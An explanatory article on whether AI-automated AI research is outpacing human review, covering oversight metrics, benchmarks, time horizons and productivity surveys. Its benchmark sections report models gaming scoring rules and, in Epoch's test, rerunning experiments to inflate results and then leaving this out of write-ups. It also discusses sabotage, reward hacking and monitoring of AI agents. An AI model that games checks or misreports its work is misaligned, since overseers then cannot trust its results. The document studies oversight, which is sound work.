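# Indicators that automated AI research is outpacing human review

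## What it means for AI research to outpace review

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, running code and using other software. They now write much of the code and run a growing share of the experiments at the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People still check this work. Human review means that a person examines a piece of AI-produced work, and can reject it, before anyone relies on it. Research outpaces review when work arrives faster than the available people can examine it properly. Researchers have proposed indicators of whether this is happening, from benchmark scores to counts of unread code.

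### The work, and what people check it for

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities. Researchers first come up with ideas and rank them, such as whether a different mix of training data would make a model better at arithmetic. They then design an experiment, which mostly means writing and debugging code and assembling datasets. Next, they run the experiment, which can be as simple as starting a program, though a large training run spreads over many machines and someone has to watch it for signs of failure. Finally, they analyze the results and use the analysis to come up with new ideas.

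Job titles at the companies follow a similar division. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The report distinguishes research scientists, who do tasks such as forming hypotheses, interpreting odd results and deciding which projects get computing power, from research engineers, who write the code, keep the runs going and fix the bugs.

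Automation has gone furthest in engineering. *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Anthropic, June 2026) describes staff who give the company's model, Claude, a loosely specified engineering problem and let it choose the method. In research, Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified. People still largely decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach, but this is changing. In one project, Claude agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that by August 2026 Claude "led" about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development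 and ran none of it fully autonomously. "Led" is one level below full autonomy on the scale the company uses, and Claude models did the rating.

Review is part of oversight. Chan and colleagues define people as having oversight of the research process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it. Reading a change helps with both. A change here is any unit of research work that alters a system or a belief, such as a code edit, a new training recipe, or an experimental result that the team accepts. The reader may catch a bug, a security hole, a comparison that does not support its conclusion or, in the worst case, sabotage by the AI system itself. Reading also maintains the working knowledge a person needs to spot the next error. This benefit is easy to overlook because losing it causes no immediate incident.

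Toner and colleagues expect automation to make review harder in two ways, since the research would yield less that people can readily follow and competition between companies would leave less time to read it. Anthropic has already experienced some of this. Favaro and Clark write that human code review became "a new bottleneck" as the company's agents produced more code. They cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when one part of a process gets faster, the parts that have not sped up set the overall pace. A bottleneck slows the work, but it also means that review is still required. It is more worrying if review stops slowing a company down because work now goes through without it.

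### Demand, capacity and the gap

To keep these cases apart, Chan and colleagues use four quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, and includes expertise and monitoring tools as well as working hours. Oversight achieved is how much actually takes place. The oversight gap is then a subtraction:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

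The formula does not include review capacity. Capacity limits how much an organisation can review, but the organisation may review far less than that because review costs money or because people are careless. A company whose many qualified reviewers approve everything without proper checks has a gap, and hiring more reviewers would not close it.

How much oversight is needed depends on how much delay and expense people will accept for a given reduction in risk, and people differ on that. Chan and colleagues therefore track changes in the demand for oversight, not its absolute level. Their framework can be used to show that the gap is growing, but not how large it is.

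Automation can shrink the gap. Agents that take over routine coding give researchers more time for checking. They leave logs and written reasoning that no human would produce, and a company can monitor them continuously, which its staff would not tolerate. AI tools can also do part of the checking. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they merge, and the company estimates in retrospect that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If AI systems come to make fewer mistakes than people do, less review is needed. Chan and colleagues compare this to higher-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software than they could in assembly code and still have it behave roughly as they intended.

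Most of these effects have a counterpart that widens the gap:

- Researchers may spend the freed hours on making models more capable, which speeds up progress and raises demand.
- A company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people who could review, and those who remain lose their detailed knowledge of the code once they stop writing it.
- AI-produced results may rest on unfamiliar mathematics, or contain errors of a kind that people do not notice.
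- Agents may make more errors than people, whether from limited ability, from training data that an attacker has poisoned, or from reward hacking, in which a system games the measure of success and leaves the task undone.
- Each decision may carry higher stakes, if the next model is a bigger jump than the last one was.
- Agents work fast, so more code, experiments and decisions need review in every week.

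An automated reviewer adds oversight but no human review, and one that runs on the same model as the author may share the author's blind spots. Writing in early 2026, Chan and colleagues found little data on which set of effects prevails. The effect of volume alone can be worked out without such data.

### Three forms of a shortage

Suppose a team has roughly five full-time reviewers, who together have 200 hours a week. They receive 400 changes a week, and each takes 30 minutes to review properly, so the work exactly fills their time. The team then gives its agents more to do, and output triples to 1,200 changes a week. Reviewing them all properly would now take 600 hours a week, three times what the reviewers have.

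If the team neither hires ten more reviewers nor slows the agents, it has three ways to handle the 400-hour weekly shortfall. It can hold every change until someone has read it properly, so that each week 400 are reviewed and 800 join the queue. After four weeks the queue holds 3,200 changes, and a new one will wait eight weeks. It can review every change by cutting each review from 30 minutes to 10. Or it can keep spending 30 minutes on each of 400 changes and let the other 800, two thirds of the total, pass unread.

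| | Wait for a new change | Time per review | Share of accepted changes that a person read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before output triples | No queue | 30 minutes | 100% |
| Hold everything for review | Two weeks longer every week | 30 minutes | 100% |
| Shorten each review | No queue | 10 minutes | 100% |
| Let the excess through | No queue | 30 minutes | 33% |

The shortage is the same size in the last three rows, but it appears as delay in one, shallow review in another and missing coverage in the third. In each row, the other two measures don't change. Someone who tracks only review coverage (the share of changes that at least one human other than the author examined) would notice the shortage in only one of the three rows.

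Real teams will probably do a bit of everything, which makes the shortage harder to spot. Suppose that out of 1,200 changes in a week, reviewers read 600 for 20 minutes each instead of the proper 30, 300 pass unread, and 300 wait. Three quarters of the changes clear the queue, people have read two thirds of those, and each reading lasts two thirds of the proper time. None of these figures looks disastrous, but their product (¾ × ⅔ × ⅔) is one third, which is the 200 hours available divided by the 600 required. This calculation gives the true size of the shortage however the team spreads it, but it requires all three figures.

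The example's weakest assumption is that 30 minutes is the right amount of review for every change. Ten minutes may be enough if the agents' changes are simpler or more reliable than the old ones, and 30 may be too few if they are stranger. Counting hours cannot settle this, so someone has to check what the shorter reviews miss. Low coverage also doesn't always mean poor oversight, because a team can choose what to leave unread. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring of its agents relies on such a choice. IT之家 reports that software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and passes about 50 of them to people. Whether 50 is enough depends almost entirely on how good the filter is.

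### Fourteen metrics, early and late

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Some come from experiments on AI systems, some from staff surveys, and the rest from records of daily operations or of the organisation as a whole. The table groups them by what they measure. "Pace" is the rate of AI progress, including progress on safety relative to capabilities.

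| Metric | Extent of automation | Pace | Demand | Capacity | Oversight achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI scores on research tasks | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| 2. AI alone against people and human–AI teams | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| 3. Staged sabotage, to test whether oversight catches it | | | | ✓ | |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | | | ✓ | | |
| 5. Fall in computing power needed for a given score | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
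| 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | ✓ | | | | ✓ |
| 9. Defects in AI output, by level of oversight | | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| 10. Real attempts by AI to subvert research | | | ✓ | | |
| 11. Researcher headcount and performance | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| 12. Division of computing power between uses | ✓ | | | | |
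| 13. Computing's share of research spending | ✓ | | | | |
| 14. Lists of what AI may do without approval | ✓ | | ✓ | | |

Ten of the metrics are ticked as bearing on how much of the research AI does, and only four on how much oversight takes place. One of those four, headcount, is at best a rough proxy. The ninth metric comes closest to measuring the gap itself. A company would take a random sample of AI-produced outputs and record whether and how a person reviewed each one, what defects later came to light, when, and how serious they were. A rising defect rate suggests a widening gap. If the level of review has stayed the same, it may also mean that the work now needs more review. Chan and colleagues rank this as the most laborious oversight metric for a company to collect. Companies would also have to agree on whether a quick glance counts as review and what counts as a defect in a scientific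 analysis.

None of the 14 indicators measures delay, one of the three forms a shortage of review can take, though most software teams could work out how long changes wait from their existing records. The list only partly covers shallow review, another of the three. Time-tracking would show the total hours spent on checking, and a permission list might state that a person must approve each training run, but Chan and colleagues concede that the approval may be perfunctory.

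Indicators also differ in timing. A leading indicator changes before the harm occurs, and a lagging one changes only afterwards. Chan and colleagues treat the first two metrics as leading, because a model must be able to do research tasks before anyone can hand them over. They describe many of the others as lagging, because those metrics register automation that has already happened, and they warn that there may be much less room to intervene by the time such figures look alarming. But a metric that lags behind automation can still change before any harm occurs. A growing review queue, for example, is evidence of past automation, yet it can appear before the first bad change slips through. Counts of defects found in production, or of successful sabotage, rise only after the harm. Staged sabotage and tests for misaligned behaviour partly fall outside this distinction, since a company can run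 both before anything has gone wrong.

Toner and colleagues make a similar division, sorting indicators into three groups. The first covers broad abilities, such as completing tasks that would take a person months, coping with vague goals and learning on the job. The second covers benchmarks for AI research itself, ordered from engineering through running experiments and generating ideas to strategy and leadership. Both groups may give early warning, because AI systems gain abilities before people adopt them. The third consists of signs inside companies, including how often people review the work they delegate or intervene in it. These signs lag behind events but reflect real use.

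The early indicators are weak where they are most needed, at the top two rungs of the ladder. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for those rungs, and they think evidence about them may arrive only shortly before full automation does. More recently, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

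Good data might not settle the argument over how far AI will progress. The workshop's participants split between those who expected rapid progress to very advanced AI and those who expected a plateau, and each side could fit contrary evidence into its view. When AI handles a task badly, for example, one observer may see a lasting bottleneck and another a temporary fault in the software tools. Indicators of review depend less on this dispute, because 800 unread changes a week are a problem under either forecast.

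### Who gets to see the figures

Nearly all of these measurements originate inside the companies. When Toner and colleagues wrote in January 2026, outsiders depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release, and they gave three reasons why the releases were patchy. Companies have little incentive to collect the data. What they do collect may be commercially sensitive, since the way a company uses AI in its own research is part of its competitive advantage. They may also select what they publish to suit a story for investors. Chan and colleagues add that a company that fears government intervention might understate how much it has automated. New transparency rules in the European Union and California did little about these indicators. Some workshop participants with government experience spoke well of companies' willingness to share information informally with agencies, and Toner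 and colleagues caution that strict legal requirements could make companies more careful about what they share.

The situation has since improved. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. But Anthropic still sets the terms of disclosure. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about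 risk and to disclose that the redactions existed. Readers can therefore learn what METR concluded but cannot check much of the reasoning.

### From indicator to tripwire

An indicator alone doesn't commit anyone to act. A tripwire is a measured threshold that people set in advance, together with the action they will take when the measure crosses it. A company that promises to "reassess" when its review queue grows has an indicator but no tripwire, because it has specified neither how much growth is too much nor what it will do in response. Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause in AI development would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A tripwire inside a single company has to specify the same things, and there the people who would have to stop work may also decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

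People can disagree about that last decision even when the threshold is in writing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a current proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for AI companies to adopt common capability limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training, and a lower loss means a stronger model. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

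A team can also set the threshold on review itself, but then the choice of measure matters a great deal. Suppose the team with 200 hours had promised to halt its agents whenever coverage fell below 90 percent. When output triples, the team has to halt them only if its reviewers let changes through unread. If the reviewers instead cut each review to 10 minutes, coverage stays at 100 percent and the agents keep running.

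## Using research-engineering benchmarks as early warning

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, used to compare AI models with each other or with human experts. Research-engineering benchmarks take their tasks from the practical work of building AI systems. An agent might have to speed up a slow training program or make a small language model better at answering questions. It gets a computer, a time limit and often a set amount of computing power. It tries something, looks at the result and tries again until time runs out, and then a program scores the final result.

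RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues at METR released in November 2024, is an early research-engineering benchmark. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven machine-learning engineering problems that agents and human experts attempt under time limits, with a program scoring the results. The experts had eight hours per attempt. An agent that improves quickly and then stalls can beat a person under a short time limit but lose to the same person under a long one, so a claim that AI outperforms experts means little unless it states the time limit.

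RE-Bench's first results are for models that are now two years old, and METR has since added other tasks. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, METR (2026) tested it on a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR also tested it on Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

### What a score is a share of

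One task may measure seconds and another the percentage of problems solved, so benchmark makers often convert each result into a share of a gap:

score = (agent's result − starting result) ÷ (reference result − starting result)

The meaning of a score depends on the reference result it is measured against. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) uses the best possible result. On one of its tasks the starting program solves 11 percent of the problems, so an agent that reaches 74 percent has closed 63 of the remaining 89 points, or 71 percent of the gap. Prime Intellect, a company that ran agents on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, used the human record. The starting program needed 3,290 training steps and the record was 2,600, so an agent that got down to 2,945 would have closed half the gap. A full score on the speedrun means matching the best human entry, while a full score on RSI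 Bench requires a perfect result, such as zero error, which may be impossible.

RSI Bench is a new benchmark, from December 2026, and models still score far below its maximum. About 60 researchers contributed its 45 tasks, which range from choosing training data to designing model architectures. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, closes an average of 29.7 percent of the gap to a perfect score. No model averages more than 6.2 percent on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Yi and Gosai conclude that AI cannot yet improve itself in a self-sustaining loop. However, Astra's average could be better or worse than a good engineer's would be.

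### When a benchmark runs out

Older benchmarks have little room left to show improvement. SWE-bench gives a model a real software project and bug report, and the model must write a fix that passes the project's tests. According to Anthropic, scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. In CORE-Bench, a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Scores on it rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum in fifteen months.

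Saturation usually sets in below 100 percent because the answer keys contain mistakes. *Automating AI Research* (Clark 2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9 percent on SWE-bench and treats this as effectively the ceiling. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) gives a clearer example in MMLU, a general-knowledge test. About 6.5 percent of its questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93 percent. The leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 percent since 2024, and differences that small may be due to chance.

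A saturated engineering benchmark has already given what warning it can about human review. Models can do this kind of work, and people will hand it to them. After that, the score stays flat even if the next model produces ten times as many changes for someone to read. Clark writes that most people he meets at the leading companies now code entirely through AI systems, and that they increasingly let AI write the tests and check the code too. SWE-bench scores don't measure this shift of testing and checking to AI, which is the change that bears on human review.

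Scores can also be too high because models cheat. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI reviewer read the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 during testing and found many cases of cheating. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model scored 88.8 on a test of command-line work, and that OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that the model sometimes cheats. An online post, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, describes a test in which three models had to train an image classifier as fast as possible. According to its title, Claude Fable 5 led in both the task and gaming its rules. Automatic scoring was supposed to save people from reading transcripts, but once models cheat, a person or another AI has to read them before anyone can trust the score.

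### Time horizons

METR responded to saturation by measuring tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time humans typically need for the tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. METR collected tasks that take a person from a few seconds to many hours, paid programmers to do them, and timed the work. One of the longer tasks, rewriting a trading simulator to run on graphics chips, took about eight hours. METR then had models attempt the same tasks and estimated the task length at which each model's success rate falls to 50 percent.

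A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of its attempts at tasks that would take a person 12 hours, however long the model itself works on them. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can be left alone with such a task. On a benchmark, a program separates the failures from the successes, but in a company a reviewer often has to do it.

The measure can be used to compare models of very different strength. Lee gives horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and Anthropic puts the recent pace at about four months. The speed surprised people who follow it professionally. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she was working at METR and thought her forecasts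 for software engineering were much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

METR's measurements became less precise as models improved. To measure a model's ability, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the collection. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for the model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom. That is over three and a half doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from 14.5 hours to eight or 20.

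Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. At that rate, Lee calculates, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and it requires someone with the right skills who can spare a month. METR has therefore estimated many of the human completion times instead of measuring them. In the version of the suite that METR (2026) released in January, only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured times. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, it could report only that the model's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours.

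In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated the suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as much longer and more open-ended. Some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but the models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

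### Making one program faster

Anthropic also runs a much simpler test on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup. By April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

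Speedups multiply, so a 52-fold speedup is a little less than three successive fourfold speedups (4 × 4 × 4 = 64), and it does not mean that Claude is thirteen times as good as the researcher. The human figure is the time needed to reach a modest target, so it does not show how far a person could get in a month. Still, the task stayed the same while the score rose seventeenfold in eleven months. Because a speedup has no ceiling at 100 percent, the test kept measuring progress long after a pass-or-fail benchmark would have reached its maximum score.

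The test is narrow, though, because the goal and the measure of success are fixed in advance, and Claude only has to rewrite the program, run it, time it and repeat. The checks establish that the faster program still works, but the speedup doesn't measure how easily an engineer could follow the code when they later have to find a fault in it.

### Research that a program cannot score

All these tests are limited because research involves more than improving a given number. It also requires thinking of the idea, deciding what evidence would settle it, and noticing when it has failed. Two studies from the second half of 2026 tried to test this broader work.

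*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, of whether models could invent a training method. Epoch chose a recent human paper that the models had not seen, on a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and were asked to beat a strong existing method. Sol did improve on it, apparently by copying older techniques, and on a generous reading achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But Sol's method trained much more slowly, and at equal running time the figure was 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

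Both models overstated their results. When progress stalled, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good-looking score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only briefly, and Sol's omitted them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to carefully check all research by such a model. This may be the study's most useful finding for reviewers. They can dismiss a weak result in a few minutes if the write-up is honest, but it can take days if the result is presented as a success, because they have to find out how many runs there were.

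The test soon became less useful because newer models had probably seen the human paper in training by the time Epoch finished the write-up. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the paper's method without mentioning the source, but its result still fell short of the original. The test also covers only one invented method, which is little evidence about invention in general.

Kirgis and colleagues went further and gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, which researchers had just submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and open web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers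 as they would a conference submission.

Reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, close to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned to explore for about 42 hours and settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The agents did far better at engineering. They debugged their machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and the only technical fault people had to fix was in the software that ran the agent. Of the eleven collaborators who had answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

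The study has weaknesses, most of which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and were co-authors of the study. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the problem is less likely to be specific to one model, but stronger models have appeared since. I would give the graders' written comments more weight than their scores because their complaints are specific enough for others to check.

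Those complaints also matter for review. One grader found the text "dense and heavily hedged", and the other could not quickly separate what mattered from noise. The papers were hard to read even though Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that these agents had hidden or misrepresented results, unlike the models in Epoch's test. The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the human experts later found most damaging but mixed them in with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats. It remains unknown whether the AI reviewers could recognise good work, because both papers were bad.

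How reassuring these failures are depends on how AI advances. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while big new ideas arrive years apart. If so, agents that are good at engineering but poor at science could still speed up the field a great deal. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research. Either way, the agents' code edits and experiment runs still need review.

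### What the warning is worth

Benchmark scores rise before AI writes much of the code. In early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could manage software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. At that time, Claude was writing a low single-digit share of the code that Anthropic merged. By May 2026, it was writing more than 80 percent. Anyone who took the benchmark results seriously had about a year to hire reviewers or change how review worked.

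Research-engineering benchmarks take little expert time to run when a program does the scoring, but the harder ones lose this advantage. Kirgis and colleagues stopped at two papers because each one needed days of work from experts on the exact question, and Epoch's researchers had to check every submission by hand. The tests that are still informative about the best models therefore take up expert reading time, which AI companies are also short of.

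Outsiders can run benchmarks without seeing a company's private records, which is an advantage over METR's October assessment of Anthropic, where the company redacted most of the best evidence. But outside testing of unreleased models still depends on the developer. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for ten business days under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and supplemented this with its own tests.

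Raw benchmark scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is, as Chan and colleagues point out. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, largely because of the speedrun, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Real work has vaguer goals than benchmark tasks and depends on other people's projects. Epoch tried to reproduce some of these conditions by testing models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average score of 65 percent for the best two models.

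Even with better tasks, benchmark scores would contain no information about reviewers, which is the main problem for anyone using them to judge oversight. Two companies that use the same model get the same score, even if one reads every change and the other reads none. Indexes that combine many benchmarks into one number have the same problem. The score is still a reason to expect more work for reviewers.

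### Putting a person in the test

A benchmark can provide evidence about human review if people take part in it. Chan and colleagues propose giving the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone and joint teams, with rules set in advance for what the people in the joint teams may do. If the person mainly oversees the AI's work and the joint team outperforms the AI alone, oversight still improves the result. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of oversight if the person and the AI divide the task and work in parallel.

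Such a test could also settle something that counting hours cannot, namely how much a shorter review misses. Take again the team with 200 reviewer hours and 1,200 changes a week. Suppose that the benchmark finds 30 defective changes in every 100 when the AI works alone, and 15 when a person has spent half an hour on each and fixed what they found. The team can give every change ten minutes, or give 400 changes half an hour and leave 800 unread. Which is better depends on what a ten-minute review leaves behind:

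| Defects left per 100 changes after a ten-minute review | Weekly defects if every change gets ten minutes | Weekly defects if 400 get half an hour and 800 go unread |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 240 | 300 |
| 25 | 300 | 300 |
| 27 | 324 | 300 |

At 20 the team should shorten its reviews, but at 27 it should review a third of the changes properly, ideally the riskiest third if it can identify them. To supply these numbers, the benchmark would need to test joint teams with different amounts of reading time and record defects as well as an overall score. Another reason to test people working alone is that their results show how much output the team would lose if it had to halt its agents, which it ought to know before it promises to do so.

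Existing studies include parts of this design. In Anthropic's project on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, two researchers spent about a week and closed 23 percent of the gap between the performance floor and ceiling. AI agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The comparison didn't include a joint team of humans and agents, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer with a few hours would have predicted this.

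METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and gave each person eight hours of active time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Limiting active human time makes sense because that is what runs short in review. But the pilot had no group in which the AI worked alone, so the results don't show whether people with Fable 5 were improving its work or waiting for it to finish.

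Chan and colleagues expect tests of this kind to be expensive, because the participants have to be skilled, and hard to compare over time, because people vary more than models do. A result labeled only "human and AI together" would be of little use for comparison if the humans were professors in one round and students in the next. Each result needs a record of who took part, how much they knew about the task and how long they spent reading.

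## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research

A benchmark measures what a model can do on a chosen task. Measuring how much the model speeds up a company's research requires studying the staff who use it or the results of their work. Two quantities are easy to confuse. Productivity uplift is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it. Progress speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in a stated earlier period. Uplift is normally larger, because better models also depend on computing power, and a researcher who codes ten times faster still has to wait for experiments to run.

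When uplift rises, reviewers receive more work to examine each week. Faster progress also gives them less time to learn how to check the systems they examine, because those systems become more capable sooner.

### Asking the staff

The easiest way to estimate uplift is to ask people how large it is. Anthropic has done this several times, and the answers have risen quickly. In November 2025, staff who used Claude Opus 4.5 heavily reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. *wunan's shortform* quotes Hjalmar Wijk, the first author of RE-Bench, who suspected that the figures were inflated but noted how little other evidence Anthropic had given against a dramatic acceleration. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its staff, who by then had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the median answer was about 4x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October,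 staff voting with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

It is hard to know what people mean by such a number. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of that AI safety organisation lists several possible meanings. For a 4x uplift they would be roughly these:

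- AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster, meetings and thinking included. Greenblatt calls this serial labour acceleration.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many employees with the same skills.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
- AI does three quarters of the work.

Making the same people four times faster is worth more than having four times as many people, because four times as many people don't get four times as much done. Saying that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI is a weaker claim than either, because people choose different work when they have AI. Suppose an engineer has Claude build a web page that displays the state of her experiments. It takes her a day instead of the four it would have taken by hand. She can truthfully report that she did the task four times faster, but she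 would never have spent four days on it, so the company has gained much less than three days of her time.

METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey, which found a median self-reported change of 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in the value of the work. Respondents estimated the change in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027.

METR has also criticised how Anthropic used such answers. In May 2026 it reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on an earlier staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and pointed to its own research on how badly people estimate these things. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was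 very low, but based this on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the survey was not public.

METR's complaints about that survey don't automatically apply to the March poll, which came later. Greenblatt objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about how it conducted the poll, including what it asked and how long people took to answer. METR wants larger samples and finer answer options, while Greenblatt would rather hear from the few employees who have thought hard about what uplift means, even if they aren't a representative sample. It seems right to start with Greenblatt's approach. A larger sample reduces random error, but it won't show what the median refers to if half the respondents are thinking of last week's tasks and half of the company's overall output.

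Even biased survey answers can reveal a trend if the bias stays the same. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) note that the uplift reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. They expect that employees overestimate the uplift, but the overestimate would have had to grow a lot to explain the whole rise. For his own forecast, Kokotajlo set the uplift in coding at 2x, half of what the staff reported.

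### Timing people with and without AI

A controlled trial can measure how long tasks take instead of relying on opinions. In METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 39 percent). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster. They were wrong about even the direction of the effect, which is a good reason to distrust the surveys.

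The trial is evidence about the tools of early 2025, and METR started a larger one that August. It involved 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The results moved towards a speedup, though both intervals include no effect:

| Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
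| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

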